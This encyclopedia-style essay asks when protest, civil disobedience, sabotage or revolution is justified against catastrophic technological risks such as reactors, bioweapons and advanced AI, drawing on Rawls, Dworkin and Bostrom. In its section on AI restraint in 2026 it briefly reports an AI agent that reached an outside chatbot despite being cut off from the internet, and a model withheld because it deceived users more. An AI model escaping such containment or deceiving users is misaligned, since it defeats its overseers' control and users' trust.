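# Political Action Outside Institutions in Response to Catastrophic Technological Risk: Whether and When It Is Justified

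## What counts as political action outside institutions?

Political action outside institutions, or extra-institutional action, is anything people do to change public policy without going through elections, legislation, courts, regulators or official negotiation. It includes both street marches and revolutions. People have often turned to it against injustices such as slavery, segregation and colonial rule, and philosophers who ask when it is justified have mostly had those cases in mind. The same question arises for nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced AI, each of which could kill vast numbers of people. The governments responsible for restraining these technologies may be slow, divided or too close to the people who build them, and citizens who believe this have to decide whether to act only through institutions.

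### One reactor and its opponents

Suppose a power company wants to build a nuclear reactor twenty kilometres upriver from a city, and the regulator has granted the licence. Some residents have read the safety documents and think a serious accident is much more likely than the regulator thinks.

People who oppose a plant can work through institutional channels by voting for a candidate who shares their view, lobbying the legislature, or suing the regulator. In *Nonviolent Action and Its Misconceptions*, the sociologist Kurt Schock (2003) offers a useful test for when people have left these channels. The outcome becomes indeterminate, meaning that no procedure fixed in advance will settle it. An election has a counting rule and a lawsuit ends in a judgment, but no rule determines what must follow when ten thousand people march past the building site.

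A petition can be political action inside or outside institutions. Collecting signatures that force a referendum is a step in an institutional procedure, but collecting them to hand to a company's directors is not. The regime also matters. Brian Martin (2022) points out in *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* that a petition is routine where the state respects civil liberties, while signing the same text under a dictatorship may put people in danger.

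A lawful march is outside institutions in the sense that it is not part of the procedure for deciding whether the reactor gets built. Candice Delmas and Kimberley Brownlee, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, class marches as legal protest, along with speeches, boycotts and donations to a cause, and note that a march can become illegal if police order the crowd to disperse. Martin would count many American marches as conventional politics because the authorities tolerate them, which makes sense for someone studying how much pressure protesters exert.

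The building workers might also strike. Schock treats an ordinary strike in a democracy as institutional because it takes place within an established system of labour relations. A wildcat strike, which workers call without going through that system, is outside institutions. Gene Sharp, who catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action in 1973, put strikes under noncooperation and marches under protest and persuasion. Noncooperation can be coercive, which the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Browse Methods* defines as making it impossible for opponents to carry out their policies. Workers who stay away long enough can prevent the reactor from being built, while marchers can only ask the company to stop.

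Suppose residents who oppose a new reactor sit down on the access road to keep the concrete trucks out. This is civil disobedience, because they break the law openly and without force in order to change a policy. On John Rawls's account, which is still the most widely accepted, they would also accept punishment to show that they respect the law in general. Their disobedience is almost certain to be indirect, meaning that they break a law they don't object to. Rosa Parks could break the bus ordinance she opposed, but a reactor licence binds only the company, so the residents have to trespass or obstruct traffic instead. Opponents of missile bases, virus laboratories and data centres are usually in the same position.

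Theorists disagree about whether civil disobedience may coerce. Some, including Brownlee, have held that it may only persuade. Martin Luther King Jr. came to think that appeals to conscience were not enough without disruption and "some form of constructive coercive power". The outward form of an act reveals little about whether it persuades or coerces. In the reactor example, residents who sit on the road for ten minutes in front of cameras are making an appeal, but if they stay for six months they may bankrupt the builder.

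Meanwhile an engineer at the company copies the safety files and leaks them anonymously. She acts on principle, but in secret, and she hopes to escape arrest. Her leak is uncivil disobedience, which is principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, destructive or forceful. Delmas and Brownlee warn that such acts, which include leaks, riots and the rescue of laboratory animals, have nothing in common except that they lack one or more of the usual marks of civility, so each kind needs its own assessment. Some people choose incivility deliberately. In 1913 the suffragist Emmeline Pankhurst defended window-smashing and arson by describing herself as a soldier in a civil war.

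Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or equipment to stop or delay an activity. A saboteur at the reactor site mainly wants the work to stop, and any message to the public comes second. People have long disagreed about whether sabotage is violence. Many scholars, and most authorities, count all damage to property as violent. Others think a protest can include minor damage and still be nonviolent if the damage clearly relates to its message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Sharp and Delmas treat property damage as a third category, neither violent nor nonviolent. The label matters because the public is quicker to turn against a protest called "violent". It seems clearest to follow Schock and keep "violence" for physical force against people, or the threat of it. Sabotage then has to be judged separately, with attention to what the saboteur damaged and whom the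 damage put at risk.

The last kind of act aimed at the plant itself is an attack on a person, such as threatening an inspector, injuring a guard, or killing an executive.

### From resistance to revolution

All of this leaves the government in place. Residents may come to think the government is the real problem, because it will keep licensing reactors whatever happens to this one. Allen Buchanan's entry *Revolution*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws distinctions that help here.

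Resistance, in his usage, can be limited to disobeying a particular law or trying to thwart a particular policy, openly or in secret, so the blockade, the leak and the sabotage all qualify. Rebels reject a government's authority entirely, but their aims differ. Anarchists want no government at all. Secessionists want a separate government for part of the territory. The province along the river, for example, might declare independence and cancel the licence on its own soil, but the old government would still rule everywhere else and might build its reactor just across the new border. Revolutionaries want to replace the national government throughout its territory by unconstitutional means.

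People in real conflicts have rarely used these terms so strictly. The American colonists were trying to secede from the British Empire but called themselves revolutionaries. Many Confederates later did the same, while the federal government called their secession a rebellion. Buchanan also mentions a stronger sense of "revolution", which requires a new type of government, such as a democracy in place of an autocracy. The weaker sense suits technological danger better, because a group could seize power only to shut down an industry and leave the form of government unchanged.

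A revolution may be nonviolent. Gandhi went willingly to jail for breaking British laws in India, as a civil disobedient would, but he aimed to end British rule. So people's methods are a poor guide to how much they want to change.

### Outside, illegal, violent

Arguments about protest often run together three words that differ in scope. "Extra-institutional" is wider than "illegal", and "illegal" is wider than "violent".

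| Action against the reactor | Outside institutions? | Illegal? | Violent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over the licence | No | No | No |
| Authorised march | Yes | No | No |
| Blockade of the access road | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anonymous leak of safety files | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage of equipment | Yes | Yes | Not unless it endangers or threatens people |
| Attack on a guard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
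| Revolution | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

The pattern holds for people who act on principle. A company that bribes a regulator also breaks the law, but it works through an institution.

The table doesn't rank these acts by harm. The philosopher Joseph Raz observed that a legal strike by ambulance workers may do far more damage than minor vandalism, and Buchanan notes that general strikes, blocked highways and disabled power grids can kill people without anyone firing a shot. At a working reactor, a lawful walkout by the safety crew could be more dangerous than breaking a window in the visitor centre. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* rightly concluded that no single scale runs from weak dissent to strong. Legality, violence, harm and persuasiveness vary separately, so an act that does well on one may do badly on another.

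### What makes a technological risk catastrophic

A catastrophic technological risk is a chance, high or low, that a technology will kill vast numbers of people or end humanity. This could happen through war, accident, misuse or loss of control.

Lawmakers have defined catastrophic risk very differently. In 2022 the US Congress added two definitions to the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events severe enough to significantly harm human civilization worldwide, and an existential risk is the potential for human extinction. Congress listed nuclear war and emerging technologies among the threats, along with asteroids and supervolcanoes. California's legislators set a much lower bar in SB 53, their 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, they count a risk as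 catastrophic if a model could foreseeably cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold may be sensible for deciding which companies must file safety reports. But it is far too low for identifying the dangers that might excuse extraordinary political action, because it would include a good deal of ordinary industry, such as railways, where a bad crash can hurt that many people.

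A single reactor is a modest case by the stricter standard. An accident there could ruin a region, while a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could ruin much of the world. But the reactor has, to some degree, three features that distinguish such dangers from the injustices philosophers had in mind when they wrote their theories of resistance.

The harm from a dangerous technology is probable and has not happened yet. Under segregation, anyone could see who had to give up a seat on the bus, whereas a nuclear reactor may run for forty years without incident, and its opponents may be wrong about the engineering. Older theories of resistance give little guidance on harm of this kind. Thomas Hobbes allowed a subject to resist only in self-defence against imminent lethal harm. John Locke was more permissive, but he assumed, as Buchanan notes, that people would not revolt until they had already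 suffered greatly under their government. If a technology could destroy a city in an afternoon, people who wait until they have suffered will be too late to prevent the harm.

Most of the victims of a technological catastrophe may be foreign or not yet born, since harms such as fallout cross borders and can affect later generations. Locke thought of government as a trustee only for the people who live under it, who could judge for themselves whether it had betrayed them. Citizens have broken the law for outsiders before, as when Americans in the Sanctuary movement illegally helped Central American asylum-seekers in the 1980s. But those asylum-seekers could say what they wanted, which people not yet born cannot do.

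The harm may also be irreversible. Legislators can repeal a segregation law, and a majority that ignores the first protest against it may listen to the tenth, but after human extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Slavery also killed people whom no reform could bring back, so the difference is one of degree. Protesters can do irreversible harm too, for example if someone kills a guard to stop the reactor when it would have run safely.

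### Five tests

Philosophers judge action of this kind by a handful of conditions, most of which come from the theory of just war.

- Just cause: the action aims to prevent or end a serious wrong. Residents have a just cause if the reactor's cooling system really is defective, and they lack one if they only dislike the view.
- Last resort: no less harmful course has a reasonable chance of achieving the aim. Residents who block the road while a court is still deciding whether to cancel the licence have probably acted too early.
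- Proportionality: the action does not cause harm that is excessive beside the harm people can expect it to prevent. Making commuters late is a small price for averting a meltdown, whereas cutting off the only hospital may not be.
- Reasonable chance of success: the action is likely enough to achieve its aim to be worth the harm. Saboteurs fail this test if they wreck a pump that the company can replace within a week.
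- Rightful authority: the people who act have the standing to do so on behalf of those they claim to protect. A dozen engineers who seize the plant in the city's name would have to explain who gave them the right.

Several of these are harder to apply than they sound. A literal last-resort condition could never be met, because people can always try something else first, such as writing another letter. Rawls held that people may stop once past attempts, including attempts by others, have shown the majority to be immovable or apathetic. Success can also be partial. Delmas and Brownlee give the example of tree-huggers who protect a forest for a while longer by delaying the loggers.

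Rightful authority becomes the hardest condition to meet as the action grows more ambitious. A marcher speaks for herself and needs nobody's permission, but revolutionaries claim to act for the whole people. Buchanan points out that they often start as a tiny minority, with no institution that could authorise them. Revolutionaries who acted against a dangerous technology would also be claiming to speak for foreigners and future generations.

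## When are existing institutions insufficient to restrain a dangerous technology?

People who break the law over a dangerous technology usually say that the institutions meant to restrain it have failed. The case for acting outside institutions depends partly on the kind of failure. A regulator may have sided with the industry, a parliament may be years behind the technology, or the danger may come from a country where the protesters have no vote.

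### Why rivals race

Competition can prevent restraint even when everyone involved understands the danger. Suppose two states (or companies) must each decide whether to race to build a new technology or hold back. The technology is worth 10 points. If both make the same choice, they get 5 points each, and if only one races, it gets all 10. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both equally. The chance of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 10% if one races and 12% if both do, since a second racer adds only a little danger.

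Now suppose each government counts the catastrophe as a loss of 20 points. If A races alone, it expects 10 − (0.10 × 20) = 8 points, while B gets nothing from the technology and expects −2. If both race, each expects 5 − (0.12 × 20) = 2.6. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| Catastrophe costs 20 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| A races | 8, −2 | 2.6, 2.6 |

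A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and end up with 2.6 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't solve it, because each side gains 3 points by breaking the promise. A treaty that penalised racing by more than 3 points would keep both sides to their promise.

The game changes if each government thinks the catastrophe would cost 100 points.

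| Catastrophe costs 100 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | −10, 0 |
| A races | 0, −10 | −7, −7 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does but will still race if B races, which makes this an assurance game. Neither side wants to cheat, so inspections that prove the other is holding back could be enough, without any penalty. A would stop regardless of B only if it put the loss from a catastrophe above 250 points, because joining a race already under way adds just two percentage points to the risk.

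So fear alone may not end a race. People who expect someone else to build the technology anyway will think their own contribution to the danger is small. Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for building advanced AI, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

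The numbers in the tables are invented, and real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have chances to punish cheating that a single round does not allow. But people in the AI industry describe their own position in much the same way. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right in its safety policy to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). The company said it would not do so lightly.

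### Regulators, voters and borders

Even without a foreign rival, regulation can also fail through capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies rarely need bribes to achieve this, because they know the technology better than officials do, hire former officials, and care more about each ruling than a scattered public does. The US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. In Japan, a commission appointed by parliament concluded that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator lay behind the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Another institution eventually stepped in in both countries, though in Japan this happened after the meltdown.

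Even an honest government may accept too much risk, because it doesn't answer to everyone who could be harmed. If a country with 4% of the world's population kept all the benefits of a risky technology and suffered 4% of the deaths in a global disaster, its voters might sensibly accept a risk 25 times greater than the world as a whole should. Counting future generations widens the gap. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, poisoned Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could vote in American elections.

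Lawmaking also takes time. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that better chips, larger investments and more efficient algorithms together increase the effective computing power available for AI about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow almost two-thousandfold in the time the AI Act took. That doesn't make AI two thousand times more dangerous, and the paper stresses that the link between computing power and ability is uncertain. A more direct sign of speed is that the share of Anthropic's research and development that its AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due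 to Safety Worries* (2026).

Finally, a danger may cross borders even when nobody is racing. If one misused pathogen could kill billions, a single country with careless laboratories would be enough to put everyone at risk, however strict other countries' laws were. Protesters face this limit as much as parliaments do, because getting a laboratory closed in their own country may only move the work abroad.

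### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's paper makes the most sweeping case that present institutions aren't enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In any large population a few people want mass destruction, and they would soon have started destroying cities.

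His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
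- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The danger of the glass-and-battery bomb comes from the first and third of these, while an arms race can arise from ordinary self-interest. Bostrom also considers harms that add up from many small acts, as with climate change, and technologies with a hidden risk of accident.

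In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom considers four remedies. He argues that trying to stop all invention would be hopeless and a disaster in itself, although it makes sense to slow the most dangerous research and speed up protective technologies. Changing people's motives would help little against weapons that are easy to make, since even halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. The remaining two remedies are far more effective policing and far stronger global governance. In the extreme version of such policing, everyone would wear a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the feeds. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

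Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and grants that both remedies could entrench tyranny, and he doesn't say that governments should build this system. Critics think he is still too sympathetic to the remedies. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object that somebody has to decide what humanity's safety requires, and that emergency measures taken in its name could erode ordinary politics and let a powerful elite pass off its own interests as everyone's. They are criticizing governments, but the objection applies equally to a dozen activists who say they are acting for humanity.

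Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* questions the urn metaphor. He argues that because inventions build on one another, researchers could map where the dangerous ones are likely to be and avoid them, much as a mechanic can mend a car without checking every part. He also suggests that totalitarian rule helps create people who want to see everything destroyed. If so, mass surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. This seems plausible, but it remains a conjecture, because his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

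A more basic limitation for anyone deciding whether to break the law is that the hypothesis does not specify a technology or a date. Even if it is true, a campaigner against a particular laboratory or data centre needs a separate argument that this technology is a black ball. Bostrom's remedies would also leave campaigners little room to act. He wants states to have the power to stop only what a very large majority strongly condemns, but a state able to intercept any small group could also intercept every blockade.

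### What treaties have achieved

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies several times, so not all such technologies are prisoner's dilemmas with no way out.

| Treaty | Early warning or proposal | Signed | Time taken | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Castle Bravo fallout, 1954 | 1963 | 9 years | Allowed underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, 1958 | 1968 | 10 years | Did not remove existing arsenals |
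| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, 1968 | 1972 | 4 years | No inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Research on the ozone layer, 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | Gave poorer countries extra time |

The Castle Bravo nuclear test exploded with a force of 15 megatons when its designers had expected about 6. The fallout caused an international outcry, and protest movements kept up the pressure. Formal talks on a test ban began in 1958 but stalled over inspections. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 then frightened both superpowers, and negotiators agreed on a treaty the following summer by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before.

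The Non-Proliferation Treaty was easier to start in one respect, because both superpowers wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. France's first test in 1960 and China's in 1964 made this urgent. President Kennedy had worried that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. But the superpowers' own arsenals kept growing, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, argues that humanity is still in an emergency because the international order has maintained the nuclear system instead of removing the threat.

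The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of existing institutions restraining a dangerous technology. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The discovery of a hole over Antarctica in 1985 made talks already under way more urgent, and governments signed before scientists had confirmed what caused it. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the kind of penalty that makes cooperation worthwhile in what would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma. Agreement was also easier because industry could sell substitutes. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals.

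The Biological Weapons Convention was the quickest to negotiate and the least effective. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value. The negotiators also avoided a long argument by leaving out inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992.

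Institutions can restrain a dangerous technology, but the better agreements took around a decade and usually needed a frightening event to prompt them. Agreements were also easier to reach where cheating was visible or companies had a substitute to sell. Four treaties are too few to give a success rate, and the sample is biased because no one would survive a total failure to study it.

### Restraint of AI in late 2026

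The laws in force require AI companies to manage risk but allow them to keep developing more capable models. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic dangers and explain how they deal with them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to these laws. Neither law limits how capable a model may be, and no treaty does either.

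Scher and his co-authors have drafted such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban the largest training runs, monitor medium-sized ones and track AI chips, which can be counted because they are specialised and expensive. The limit on training runs would be lower than the computing power used to train some existing models. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

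The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ask for less. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI research, but they don't call for a pause now. They agree on little beyond that, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing may do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than panic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an international body to set standards for new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both endorsed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In September, 22 scientists and other experts, including senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft,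 called for auditors inside AI companies and concrete safety requirements. Auditors could give officials the knowledge they lack, but if the industry helps choose what auditors check, it could also gain a new way to capture its regulators.

The companies have voluntarily shown more restraint than a strict prisoner's dilemma would predict. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. It paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because an AI agent that was supposed to be training without internet access had reached an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed with the internet cut off. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1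 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on safety tests and deceived users more. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company's new safety requirements are slowing its releases.

These halts delayed OpenAI in a race, so they count as real restraint. But they were short, and the company itself decided when to stop and restart. Its rivals had no duty to do the same. In August Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

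### Last resort when time is short

Institutions may be insufficient because they are slow, captured or closed. A slow institution is moving towards restraint but may act only after the harm has occurred. The test ban talks were slow, and so far the efforts to pace AI are too. People facing a slow institution have reason to speed it up or give it more time, but little reason to wreck it.

A captured institution sides with the industry whatever the evidence shows. People may still be able to turn to a court, legislature or newspaper that the industry doesn't control, and the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission shows that this can work. A closed institution gives the people in danger no way to influence its decisions. Residents of Sverdlovsk could not vote out the officials who ran the anthrax plant, or even find out what it made. Foreigners and future generations similarly have no vote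 in a democracy, although they may have allies inside it who can speak for them.

Rawls's test of last resort depends on what people have already tried, so it is poorly suited to a danger with a deadline. Bostrom points out that safeguards may be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. They may also take years to build. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) found that most plans for halting AI rely on some tools that do not yet have working prototypes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that if the hard safety problems take decades to solve, a world already racing to build AI will struggle to stop for long enough.

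Waiting for proof that institutions have failed prolongs people's exposure to the danger. If a reactor has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the nearby city faces an almost 10% chance of one during a five-year lawsuit. So it seems reasonable to judge last resort by whether institutions can be expected to act in time. If a plant will start up in March and the court will rule in September, its opponents already know that the ruling will come too late. They should still ask the court for an injunction, which might delay the start-up until the ruling.

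People can use a deadline that nobody can date to justify almost anything. Someone who had decided in 2015 that superintelligence was two years away would have declared lawful politics exhausted by 2017. People who claim that time has run out should at least be able to name the lawful route, estimate roughly how long it would take, and show doubters why the harm could come first. Their own plan must work faster than the lawful route. It must also be the least harmful plan that would work, so a regulator's failure doesn't justify sabotage when a march, a boycott or a strike might still succeed.

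Some institutions that allow a dangerous technology are not slow, captured or closed. A legislature may have heard and understood the evidence and decided, with the support of most voters, that the risk is worth taking. Opponents of that decision may be right about the danger, but they can't claim that the legislature didn't listen to them.

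## May citizens of a democracy break the law over a danger the majority accepts?

When a democratic legislature has understood the warnings about a technology and permitted it anyway, opponents who break the law need to explain why their own estimate of the risk should excuse them from rules that bind everyone else. Philosophers argued about this in the 1980s, when protesters were blocking the gates of missile bases in Western Europe. In 2026 a San Francisco jury faced a version of the same question when it tried a retired teacher who had helped blockade OpenAI.

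### Rawls on clear injustice

Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, a text from his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, assumes a "nearly just" society. He means a democracy that treats its citizens fairly for the most part but commits some serious injustices. Citizens of such a country may break the law under three conditions:

- The wrong is substantial and clear. Normally that means a serious violation of equal basic liberties, such as the right to vote, or a blatant denial of equal opportunity.
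- The protesters have appealed to the majority by normal means, in good faith, and failed.
- The constitution could survive if every group with an equally good case did the same.

The first condition causes the most trouble for people who protest against a risk. When a state denies a minority the vote, anyone can see it in the law or in how officials behave, without studying the effects of institutions. Rawls contrasts this with economic policy. Whether a tax law is fair to the poor depends on theory, statistics and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch". He would leave such disputes to ordinary politics as long as everyone's basic liberties are secure. Economic injustice can be serious, but people who break the law over it can't appeal clearly to principles that the majority already accepts, and they will struggle to show that self-interest hasn't biased them.

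A dispute about a reactor looks much more like the dispute over the tax law than the one over the denied vote. Suppose the regulator puts the chance of a serious accident at one in 100,000 a year, and the plant's opponents put it at one in 500. Both sides agree that irradiating a city would be terrible, but they disagree about valves, earthquakes and operator error, and sitting down in the road gives the public no new evidence about any of these. Experts on advanced AI have even less evidence, because no superintelligence exists whose record they could examine.

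The third condition also matters more than it first appears to. In January 2021 a few dozen protesters, some of whom thought Covid vaccines were deadly, caused officials to close the entrance to a mass vaccination site in Los Angeles for about an hour. If sincere fear of mass death is enough to justify a blockade, then it justified this one. Rawls suggests that groups with equally strong claims should coordinate to keep their total lawbreaking within bounds. That could work for several minorities who all want equal rights, but it seems hopeless for groups with opposite fears, such as people who want reactors closed to prevent accidents and people who want them built to slow climate change.

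It may seem odd that Rawls would let citizens break the law when the state bars them from holding office, but not when it lets a company poison them, since death takes away every liberty. But his main concern is how clear the wrong is, and some risks are clear. If a regulator hid the results of a failed test on the reactor's cooling system, the residents could cite those results as evidence. Rawls also calls his conditions presumptions and expects exceptions.

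Peter Singer raised a deeper objection in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973). He asked why protesters should have to appeal to the majority's existing idea of justice when that idea may itself be wrong. For example, a majority that gives no weight to people who will be born 200 years from now will not see endangering them as unjust until someone persuades it otherwise.

### Dworkin's challenge to the missile protesters

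In 1983, NATO was about to station new American missiles in West Germany and other European countries, and many people had broken the law to oppose them. That year Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, discussed nuclear protest in a talk to a conference of West Germany's Social Democrats in Bonn. He published the talk in 1985 as "Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest".

Dworkin wanted a theory that people could use without first agreeing about the missiles. Each side thinks it is right, so saying that lawbreakers are justified when they are right doesn't settle the dispute. He asked instead what sort of conviction the lawbreaker has, and what someone with that conviction may do.

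| Kind of disobedience | What the lawbreaker believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity-based | Obeying the law would mean doing something that conscience forbids | A Northerner before the American Civil War refuses to hand over a fugitive slave |
| Justice-based | The majority is wronging other people | Black students sit at a segregated lunch counter |
| Policy-based | The majority is making a dangerous mistake that will hurt everyone, including itself | Protesters block the road to a missile base |

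Dworkin was most permissive about disobedience based on integrity. A Northerner told to hand over an escaped slave can't wait for the next election, because once he complies the harm is done. His refusal also doesn't have to change the law, since he only needs to avoid taking part.

People who break the law over justice or policy are trying to change what the government does, so they must consider whether their plan will work and whether it will do more harm than good. They should also try ordinary politics first. Dworkin divided their methods into persuasive and non-persuasive strategies. A persuasive strategy forces the majority to listen, in the hope that it will change its mind. A non-persuasive strategy makes the policy more burdensome until the majority gives up, whether or not it has changed its mind. The burden might be fear, but it can also be traffic jams or a large police bill.

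Persuasive disobedience fits well enough with majority rule, since the majority still decides. Non-persuasive disobedience is harder to justify, but Dworkin accepted it as a last resort against serious injustice if it was nonviolent and had a reasonable chance of success. He reasoned that the majority has no right to oppress a minority, so forcing it to stop takes away nothing it was entitled to.

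He thought this reasoning failed for policy. We need majority rule because people disagree about what is good for everyone, and they disagree in this way about missiles that are supposed to protect the whole country. If a minority can make a policy so burdensome that the majority gives it up, the minority has made the decision. Supporters of the missiles could do the same after losing a vote.

That left persuasive disobedience, which Dworkin doubted would do much good in this case. Whether new missiles would deter the Soviet Union or provoke it was a complicated question. Illegal protest did not help anyone answer it, and might make both sides more stubborn. He concluded that breaking the law over the missiles was very difficult to justify, whatever one thought of them, and that supporters of such protest now had "the burden of showing how a working theory could accept it".

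### Was the protest persuasive?

Richard Norman's *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest* (1986), which borrowed Dworkin's title, took up the challenge. Norman complained that philosophers usually conclude only that disobedience is sometimes justified if the issue is serious enough and other methods have failed, which leaves all the practical questions open. He welcomed Dworkin's attempt to be more exact but rejected his conclusion about missiles.

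In a 1987 reply to Dworkin in the journal *Political Studies*, Robert Goodin argued that anti-nuclear disobedience is an attempt to persuade. This is plausible for most such protests. A few hundred people who sit in front of a military base for an afternoon know that the army can carry them away and bring in the missiles the next day. They can't make the policy too difficult to carry out, so if they achieve anything, it will be by getting people to think about it.

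Bertrand Russell, who spent a week in jail in 1961 for helping to organise a sit-down against nuclear weapons, gave a similar defence. He said that newspapers paid little attention when campaigners described the dangers lawfully, but reported on campaigners who broke the law. Dworkin was right that a sit-down contains no argument about deterrence, but someone who sees a respectable neighbour go to jail may wonder why and read the arguments. Rawls makes a related point when he says that people must "pay a certain price" to convince others that they are sincere.

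This defence weakens as public debate goes on. By the end of 1983 West Germans had been arguing about the missiles for four years and had held a national election that March, so it is hard to believe that many of them had never considered the issue. Superintelligence is different because no country has yet held an election in which it was the main question. Elected representatives in Europe and California have made a decision of sorts by passing laws on AI. But voters have had much less chance to consider superintelligence, and persuasive disobedience makes most sense when a majority has accepted a danger without thinking about it much.

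Dworkin's critics can also deny that the dispute was only about policy. Nuclear deterrence involves threatening to kill millions of civilians in another country. Many opponents of the missiles thought this threat was wrong even if it worked, which would make their protest justice-based. A soldier who refused to help launch the missiles might also have had an integrity-based reason.

People can describe almost any policy they dislike as an injustice. One way to test such a complaint is to ask what would make them drop it. An opponent of segregation would not drop the complaint if a study showed that segregation made everyone richer, but most opponents of a reactor would if they became convinced that the chance of an accident was one in a billion. The reactor opponents' complaint therefore depends on a factual claim that the majority disputes. It may still be about justice, since a family would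 also stop objecting to a factory's waste if the waste turned out to be harmless. But calling the danger unjust doesn't let protesters avoid the disagreement about how large it is.

### Risk without consent

Suppose a man points a gun with a thousand chambers and one bullet at a stranger, pulls the trigger, and nothing happens. Most people would say he wronged the stranger. A majority vote by the neighbours beforehand would not excuse him. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, also used the image of a gun when he said outside San Francisco's City Hall that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

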